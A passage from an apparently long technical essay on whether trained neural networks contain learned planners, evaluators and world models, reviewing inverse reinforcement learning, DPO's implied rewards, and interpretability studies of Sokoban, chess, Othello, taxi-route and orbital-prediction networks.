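*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) extends the idea to stored values. If only the distant future counts, a value function has to satisfy certain constraints whatever the final utilities are. In a world without chance, the value of a junction must equal the highest value of any place the agent can reach next, so valuing a junction at 9 when its best neighbour is worth 7 must be a mistake. This could help researchers check a value function they have already found, but it doesn't imply that a network contains one.

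The toy theorem covers only a deterministic world in which the agent always sees the current state. Applying it to an agent also requires a reason to think that the agent cares only about final states. Training on checkable tasks provides a partial reason, since the reward depends on whether the finished answer passes, but such training could still produce only habits.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

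An agent's behaviour doesn't determine what its goal is, even if an observer knows that the agent has one and pursues it perfectly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that this set always includes the function that assigns zero to everything, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most from worse ones, which is a sensible rule of thumb but isn't justified by the behaviour itself.

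Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does paying a walker 3 whenever it enters the square and charging it 3 whenever it leaves, as long as no walk begins or ends there. In general, one can choose any function Φ of the situation and replace the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the best policy stays the same. An observer therefore can't tell from the walker's route whether it enjoys arriving at the square.

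Other ambiguities matter more, but extra observations can reduce them. If the café moves across town and the walker follows it, the walker probably didn't just like the old street. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a version of this for agents that choose partly at random but favor better options. An observer can recover the reward by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates for future rewards.

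That solution assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They model an agent as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π.

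Suppose that a walker always takes route A. All of these descriptions fit:

- It likes the café and plans well.
- It hates the café and reliably picks the worst option by its own standards.
- It wants nothing and takes route A whatever the rewards are.
- It gets a reward of 1 for taking route A and 0 for anything else, and picks whatever pays most immediately.

More observations don't help, because each description can be extended to fit the walker's behaviour in every new town. Choosing the simplest description doesn't help either. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must together contain enough information to generate the policy, so they can't be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The last two descriptions are among the simplest because they add only a few lines to the policy, while an account of the walker's real tastes and biases would probably be longer.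 The description with the opposite tastes is almost exactly as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner.

These results depend on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. But they show that an observer needs some assumption about what counts as rational. People make such assumptions all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational.

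Looking inside the agent removes some of the ambiguity. A researcher who found only a stored response for route A could reject the description in which the walker plans. But reversing both signs may make no real difference to the mechanism. A network that picks the option with the lowest penalty and one that picks the option with the highest value can perform the same computation under different labels, and both have an evaluator.

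### The reward that any policy implies

Language models seem to offer a way around this problem, because a simple formula turns their probabilities into rewards. In the classical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training program rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. If π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y to a certain request and π_ref(y) is the reference probability, training tries to maximise

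average reward − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Since β ln Z is the same for every answer to a given request, the first term determines the reward up to a constant.

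Suppose there are two answers, "yes" and "no", and β is 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The implied rewards are ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47 for "yes" and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 for "no", plus the constant. They differ by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Conversely, a reward of 1.39 for "yes" and 0 for "no" multiplies the odds of "yes" by four, which changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2.

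Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula to train a language model without a separate reward model, from pairs of answers that people have compared. It adjusts the policy until the implied rewards fit the comparisons. The constant cancels because both answers in a pair respond to the same request.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend this from whole answers to single tokens. Their subtitle calls the language model "secretly" a Q-function, which is a function Q(s, a) that gives the total future reward expected after action a in situation s. When an agent trains with a penalty of this kind, its best policy is

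π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), with V(s) = β ln Σ e^(Q(s, a)/β)

where the sum runs over all actions. A language model's last layer produces a number for each possible token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the same formula. If one simply calls the logits Q, the model becomes the optimal Q-function for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues say that this is always true, and add that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

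Any policy that gives every option some probability has an implied reward, so having one is not evidence of an evaluator. An untrained network with random parameters has an implied reward, and so does a loaded die. If the die lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time, its implied reward, measured relative to a fair die, is higher for six than for any other number by ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

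The implied reward also depends on the choice of reference policy. With β still equal to 1, the same trained policy implies three different preferences:

| Reference policy (yes / no) | Trained policy (yes / no) | Implied reward of "yes" minus that of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.81 |

The finished model is identical in all three rows, so the implied reward can't be a property of the model alone. The reference policy doesn't run when someone uses the model, and the model doesn't have to calculate the ratio to answer.

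If training reached the best policy for a known reference and a known β, the reward implied by the formula matches what the training program rewarded, so it describes an evaluator outside the model. Rafailov and colleagues also found that DPO-trained models gave better answers when a program kept several likely continuations at each step and finally chose the most probable. This shows that the model's probabilities contain useful information about quality. But the program compares the continuations, and the result doesn't show whether the model scored anything internally before producing those probabilities.

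The ambiguity about the square also applies to single tokens. β times the logarithm of the ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in value when the token is added to the text. A high figure may mean that the token itself earned a reward, or only that it made a later reward more likely.

### What would a stronger theorem need?

A theorem that excludes the twitching robot must restrict what the agent's utility can depend on, for example to outcomes well after the choice. It must also assume something about how well the agent pursues that utility, or Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives will all fit the agent's behavior. Richens and colleagues meet both requirements by giving the agent a goal and measuring its success, but an agent that receives its goal with each request doesn't have to store one.

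Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, in which an agent has to bet in the afternoon using only a note from the morning, suggests how to change that. Suppose the morning's information is how good each destination is. In the afternoon, someone offers the walker a choice between a certain visit to the park and a gamble that leads to the café with probability p and home otherwise. If p could be anything, the note has to distinguish a park worth 4 from a park worth 6, because the walker should take the gamble at p = 0.5 only if the park is worth 4. With enough destinations and offers, the note must determine the whole utility scale, apart from its unit and zero point.

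In a trained network, the parameters are the note. The argument would apply only to standards that the network must already have, such as what makes a proof elegant when the user hasn't explained it. The network would also have to choose almost optimally by those standards across a wide variety of offers, and the note would have to be as short as possible, as in Wentworth's version.

Even this would place a ranking in the agent's memory without showing that the agent applies it to predicted outcomes. Proving the middle claim would require limiting the agent's size or computation to exclude lookup tables, then showing that no agent within that limit can choose well unless it scores what it predicts. This is the compression argument, which remains informal.

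## Do game-playing networks learn to plan when no planner is built in?

The theorems about consistent choices don't show what a trained network computes, so researchers have to examine its internals. Games are a good place to start because researchers know the exact rules and can work out what a planner should predict. The best-studied case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player on a small grid pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

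### A network that behaves like a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban with no built-in predictive model or search. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. It keeps its memory from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation.

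The network was trained by model-free reinforcement learning. The reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, and -1 for taking a box off, with a small penalty for every step. The network outputs a policy and a value estimate. The training program used the value estimate as a critic, but the estimate doesn't select moves during play.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new four-box levels. A standard convolutional network solved 92%, and an agent built to simulate possible futures solved 84%.

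Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour and tested for several signs of it. One was generalisation. With only 10,000 training levels, the DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. Another sign was better performance with extra thinking time. Making the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

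If the agent were only following a stored habit, waiting in front of an unchanged board shouldn't improve its play, so the network must be doing some useful calculation during the wait. But this evidence comes from behaviour, so the calculation could be something other than planning.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC of the same design and used probes to look for plans in its activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both depend on what the agent does later in the level, so the current board doesn't directly show them.

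Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for its square. It did far better than a similar probe that received the board itself, so the network had apparently done most of the computation behind the predictions. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To check whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. The network normally takes the short one. The researchers changed the activations to represent "no box will leave here" along the short route and a push towards the long route at the box's starting square. When they did this in the last layer, the agent pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random changes of similar size. In a matching test with routes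 for the agent itself, the figures were 98.8% and 27.8%. The box test worked less well in the first layer, where the figures were 56.2% and 31.5%.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder, standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing the network's represented direction for a push changed the actual push in 49.3% of cases. The edits seemed to work only where the new push wouldn't obviously trap the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. When they forced a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

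### How the plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They partly worked out the algorithm from the network's weights and found that the plan can be read without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of planned routes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

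The plan forms in several stages:

1. The network marks moves that lead away from each box and moves that lead into each target.
2. Small patterns of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, extend these fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a straight line more strongly than a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
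4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. The network copies the box's route into channels for the agent's own movement, finds a path to the box, and extracts the next step.

Suppose a target is six squares to the right of a box, with nothing in the way, so the plan needs six pushes. The network starts by marking the first push and the last. If each update extends the route inward by one square from each end, the route is complete after two updates. Starting with only the first push and adding one square per update would take five.

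Thinking time helps because information moves only a short distance in each update, so the network needs several updates to plan a long route. If the agent acts before the route is complete, it may push the nearest box onto the nearest target and block the other boxes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that the network solved only after six steps of thinking time. Without that time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

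The network also gains time to think by sometimes walking in a circle near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to think for six steps removed about 75% of these circles. The plan it represented also improved faster while it circled than at comparable times. When the researchers retrained the network with the option to stand still, which reduced reward less than walking, it often stood still instead.

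Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the mechanism by damaging it. Erasing what the 59 route channels carried over from the previous step reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference. In another test, they turned the negative numbers at obstacles into positive ones. In the channels for distant moves, this stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1% of cases, and in one level the plan then went straight through a wall.

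Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same main components. In the network that the researchers followed through training, the competition between directions appeared within 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training run. Gradient descent found a planning procedure quickly in Sokoban, although Hubinger and colleagues had worried that it might never reach a search because the parts of a search are useless on their own.

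### Does anything score the alternatives?

A network could represent one route and follow it without comparing it with any other. Bush and colleagues offered only examples as evidence of comparison, such as a plan that first followed an obvious but blocked route and then changed to a longer one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find a representation of each plan's value. The thinking time a level needed also didn't match the number of positions a standard search algorithm would examine.

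In later work on the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues examined a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared in the activations at once, until the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained. They argue that the activations work partly like a value function. Targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, these spread along the route, and the network selects the strongest option.

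The numbers don't estimate reward accurately, though. Since every step reduces the reward by 0.1, a good estimate would be lower for a longer route, but the activations don't reflect length. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they join up sooner. To show this, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of its target. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, it chose the shorter one.

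These activations rank options and affect what the network does, so they count as an evaluator. The extension weights contain part of a predictive model, because they encode where each push moves a box. The middle claim therefore seems to hold for this network, although both parts are crude.

The strong claim looks doubtful. The same activation represents where a box will go and how strongly the network favours sending it there. The preference for short routes comes from how fast the extension weights work, and these weights are also the predictor, so an engineer who wanted the network to prefer long routes would have no separate evaluator to replace.

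Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say that the DRC settles whether mesa-optimisers exist. That depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it is debatable whether growing and pruning pieces of routes is a search through plans, and whether the marks around the targets are an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

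### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search. Its policy network can also play alone, by processing a position once and assigning each legal move a probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied this network without the search. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It receives the current position as input, unlike networks trained on lists of Othello moves, which have to infer the board from the moves.

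The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them, and those that Leela's network got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though the rook won't go there until White's next turn.

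To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing the activations for one square with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) was enough, on average, to reduce a 50% probability of the right first move to about 13%. Replacing those for the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

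The team also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million comparable numbers in the network, had an effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe identified the square of the later move with 92% accuracy, versus 15% when the same probe was used on a network with random parameters.

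These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. The puzzles were also unusually hard, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

In later work, Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one sequence of moves, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on "forgotten puzzles" to find out whether the mechanism fails there or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override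 look-ahead. So a network may predict a good continuation and still play a different move that its priors favour, much as a rat can dislike a food and still press the lever for it.

### Storing a planner's answers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, deliberately trained networks to reproduce the results of planning. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one computer about 24 years to produce. They trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

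During play, a small program gives the network the current position and each legal move in turn, then plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. This is amortised planning, because Stockfish did the searching before the game. The player resembles the walker with stored values, except that it can also produce values for positions it has never encountered. The player has an evaluator by design, and the program compares the moves outside the network.

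Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the network isn't a lookup table of positions. On the chess site Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. The ratings below come from a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, so they aren't comparable with the rating against humans.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
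|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, with tree search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network came close to its teacher, Stockfish, but failed about 23 times as many puzzles. Some of its weaknesses illustrate the limits of stored values. When Stockfish can force checkmate, the training data give the position a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate takes three moves or five. The network may then rate several winning moves as equally good. It can switch from one winning plan to another between moves and let a won game slip into a draw or a loss. A planner that looked ahead to the checkmate could measure its progress towards it. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by consulting Stockfish when the network's five best moves all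 had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the player relied on search in those positions.

A chess master who looked at the games also noticed occasional tactical mistakes. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network can't detect repetitions because its input is only the current position.

"No search" describes the program around the network, not necessarily the network itself. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead. Its good performance on new positions doesn't show whether it did.

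### A planner in the training data

The chess results are seriously limited as evidence about what training produces by itself, because both networks learned from engines that search. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on values from Stockfish. Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela's network that had learned from games in which an earlier network used tree search. Each network therefore has a planner in its causal history, which is enough to satisfy Garrabrant's broadest version of the conjecture. These studies can't show whether training produces look-ahead because it is the best way to play chess well or only because it is a good way to predict what a searching engine will do.

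The limitation also matters for language models, because much of their training text comes from people who planned. Leela's network shows that a system trained to copy a planner can develop its own look-ahead, although the training didn't require any particular internal method.

The Sokoban networks learned from rewards, with no planner to copy. Any planning they do came from that training and from the design of the network.

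### Learning the two-step task

In a much simpler setting, reinforcement learning can also produce behaviour that looks model-based. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a recurrent network trained with model-free reinforcement learning on a version of the two-step task, modified so that planning would earn more reward. In the usual analysis, the trained network behaved like a planner.

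This can happen because the network learns in two ways. The training program slowly adjusts its parameters over many episodes. Once the parameters are fixed, the network's memory still changes from trial to trial, and these changes can follow a different learning rule from the one that trained the network. Guez and colleagues cite a later paper by Wang and colleagues, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), to support the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour.

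*Been There, Done That* (2018) adds a memory for individual past episodes. In its version of the task, a barcode-like picture appears at the second stage and can remind the agent of an earlier episode. The agent learned to use these memories in a model-based way, alongside strategies that gradually average over many trials.

But *Learning to reinforcement learn* claims only that its result reflects planning if one follows standard practice in neuroscience. The network could have learned a fixed rule that only looks like planning, as some of Akam and colleagues' simulated learners did. These experiments therefore support the weak claim, while the Sokoban studies support the middle claim because they also changed the plan inside the network.

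### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

The Sokoban results show that a network can develop a predictor and an evaluator even when its designers build neither. Training a suitable network with reward on a varied set of hard levels was enough. Model-free training can therefore produce more than stored responses.

The network's design probably helped a great deal. A DRC repeats the same calculation many times, and its memory is laid out like the board, so a route can spread from square to square much as a box moves. When Guez and colleagues replaced this memory with an ordinary one, the network solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

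Proving that planning is necessary would require ruling out every other way to reach the same performance, which studying networks that plan can't do. Researchers chose Sokoban and hard chess puzzles because these seemed to require planning, and the DRC because it already behaved like a planner, so these cases don't show how often capable networks plan. The standard convolutional network that solved 92% of levels may have a planning procedure that nobody has looked for, or it may rely on good heuristics.

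Damaging the DRC's plan shows that this network depends on it, but not that every capable network must plan. A network that had learned another method would depend on something else. The test also erased only what the channels carried over from the previous step, so the network could still form at least part of a new plan before each move.

Explicit search improves performance in both games. Leela gains 566 rating points from it in the tournament, which corresponds to an expected score of about 96% against its own policy network under the usual rating formula. On the hardest Sokoban levels, Guez and colleagues' best DRC solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours. These gaps suggest that stored answers and brief internal calculation are not enough for the hardest problems. But the results come from particular networks with limited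 size and training, and a larger network might close the gaps without any search at play time.

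## Do language models contain a predictive model of the world?

Unlike the Sokoban networks, which trained on a single game, a language model trains on all kinds of text. When researchers claim that it has a "world model", they may mean that it predicts the next token well (in chess, a plausible next move), that it represents the current state of whatever the text describes (where the pieces stand), or that it predicts what an action would change (where the pieces would stand after a certain capture). Only the last of these is a predictive model in the sense that matters for planning.

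In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) likewise define a world model by what it predicts about the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds that a useful model must predict how things change when someone intervenes, as well as which observations tend to occur together.

Good next-token prediction is weak evidence of the other two abilities. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

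### Othello from a list of moves

The best-known evidence that such networks represent a state comes from Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top choice was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. They also trained a second network on games that never opened on C5, one of the four possible opening squares. When tested on games that did open there, it had an error rate of only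 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain its accuracy.

A probe with a hidden layer could read the state of the board from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random parameters. A simpler probe, limited to a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong more than 20% of the time. This left some doubt about whether the network or the more powerful probe had computed the state of the board.

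Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the categories the simple probe used. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A weighted sum can't easily convert between the two encodings, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. When the simple probe classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", it was right 99.6% of the time.

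Both teams also changed the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that they represented one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's top choices with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, simply by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

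These interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board to choose its output. Other networks also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples, and that they learned similar features.

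### Many small rules

Because the network has only eight layers of calculation and an Othello game can have 60 moves, it can't update the board after each move, as a person would. It has to work out the whole board at once from the list of moves.

The network seems to do so with many local rules. For example, one neuron becomes active if someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors. It also applies only to those squares, so the network needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Researchers who examined the neurons concluded that the network probably relies on many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a more compact procedure.

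Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer of the network than the correct board. Most squares are full by then, so the network may be able to find legal moves from simpler cues, without the whole board. But changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed the moves it predicted in these late positions, so it seems to use more than one method at the same time.

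A collection of local rules can still be a representation of the state, but it may be much less reliable than a compact one, since each rule has to be learned separately and can fail separately. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that gradient descent tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces and mix unrelated concepts together, even in networks whose output is perfect. Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Some came from a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked, and these had orderly internal parts, unlike networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The Othello rules fit the hypothesis, but tiny picture-drawing networks are weak evidence about large language models.

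### Places and objects in ordinary text

Evidence from ordinary language is older and concerns simpler states. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which two language models, after further training on artificial language tasks, at least weakly encoded the state of the world described. They also cite Patel and Pavlick's 2022 finding that language models could connect words for directions and colours to a simple model world. Gurnee and Tegmark found that projecting a language model's internal numbers onto a suitable plane can produce a map of the world.

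A map of cities, however, represents fixed facts. A model could encode the locations of Paris and Lyon and still fail to track a traveller who moves between them in a story. Tracking the traveller would be more like tracking the board in an Othello game, and even tracking the board only involves moves that have already been made.

### Good routes from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network can navigate well without an accurate map. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of turns and trained networks to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The street map they used had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

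The network that trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting point and destination. It can't have stored routes for all of the roughly 21 million possible pairs, because it trained on only 2.9 million routes. Simple probes could also read the current intersection from all three networks.

The researchers then gave each network two routes to the same intersection, on the way to the same destination. The network should allow the same turns after either route. They counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. In another test, a program sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, as a detour might, but always left a route to the destination.

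| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Two routes to one place treated alike | Valid journeys, 10% detours | Valid journeys, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered distances | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from the journeys the random-walk network produced. The map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. Ordinary mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct journeys at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

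So even the weak claim needs qualifying, because an observer can infer something about Manhattan from the networks' choices, but not one accurate map that accounts for all of them. This is consistent with the theorem that sufficiently general agents encode an accurate model, since a network that fails after a detour isn't general in the required sense.

The training data probably explain much of the difference between the networks. Shortest routes contain few wrong turns, so a network trained on them gets little information about where a wrong turn leads, while random walks show the results of all kinds of turns. The same thing happened in Othello. A network trained on random games did well in the researchers' tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games did badly in the tests and failed immediately after forced moves. The championship network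 had far fewer games to learn from, so the amount of data may also have mattered. Language models train mostly on what people chose to write, which is more like the championship games, although that text also contains plenty of mistakes and their consequences.

The team also tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 treated them alike only 21% of the time. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so 53% of the time. Newer models may do much better, so these figures mainly show that a model can solve a puzzle without consistently representing what the clues imply.

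### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and his law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a network acquires knowledge like Kepler's or like Newton's.

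Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended on a single mass and did not include distance. A simple method that received the true positions, speeds and masses led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

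The network's failure is understandable because it could succeed in training by continuing each orbit, without working out any force. The training data contained no examples of a planet being pushed or changing mass, so the network did not need to predict the effects of such changes. It could therefore predict the next observation almost perfectly without having a general way to predict the effects of actions.

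Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network's design was partly responsible. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Tokens for neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as tokens for distant ones, and the network only partly learned which were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate gravity.

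Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get something closer to Newton's account, they also limited how many past positions the network could use. If r is the planet's position, Δt the time between observations and a the acceleration, then for short intervals

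r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration bends it towards the sun. A network given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse to them and extend it. A network given only the last two positions must compute the acceleration, and Liu and colleagues report that theirs developed internal representations of the force. Whether a network learns the mechanism may therefore depend on whether its design allows an easier way to predict the next position.

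Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of mid-2025. Each model received a planet's path through 450 points and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to work out the force at the others without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models had certainly encountered Newton's law in training. But the test covered only five solar systems, and a model that fails to recognise unlabelled numbers as forces may still be able to apply the law when asked.

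### What would an action change?

Some next-token prediction requires predicting what an action does. Suppose a transcript of a computer session shows a folder with two files, a command that deletes one, and a command that lists what remains. To predict the list, a language model has to take the deletion into account. People can use this ability to simulate events by describing a situation and an action and having the model write what happens next. The model then serves the same function as MuZero's dynamics function g, but uses descriptions instead of hidden states. Guan and colleagues (2023) used language models in a related way to build world models for a planning system.

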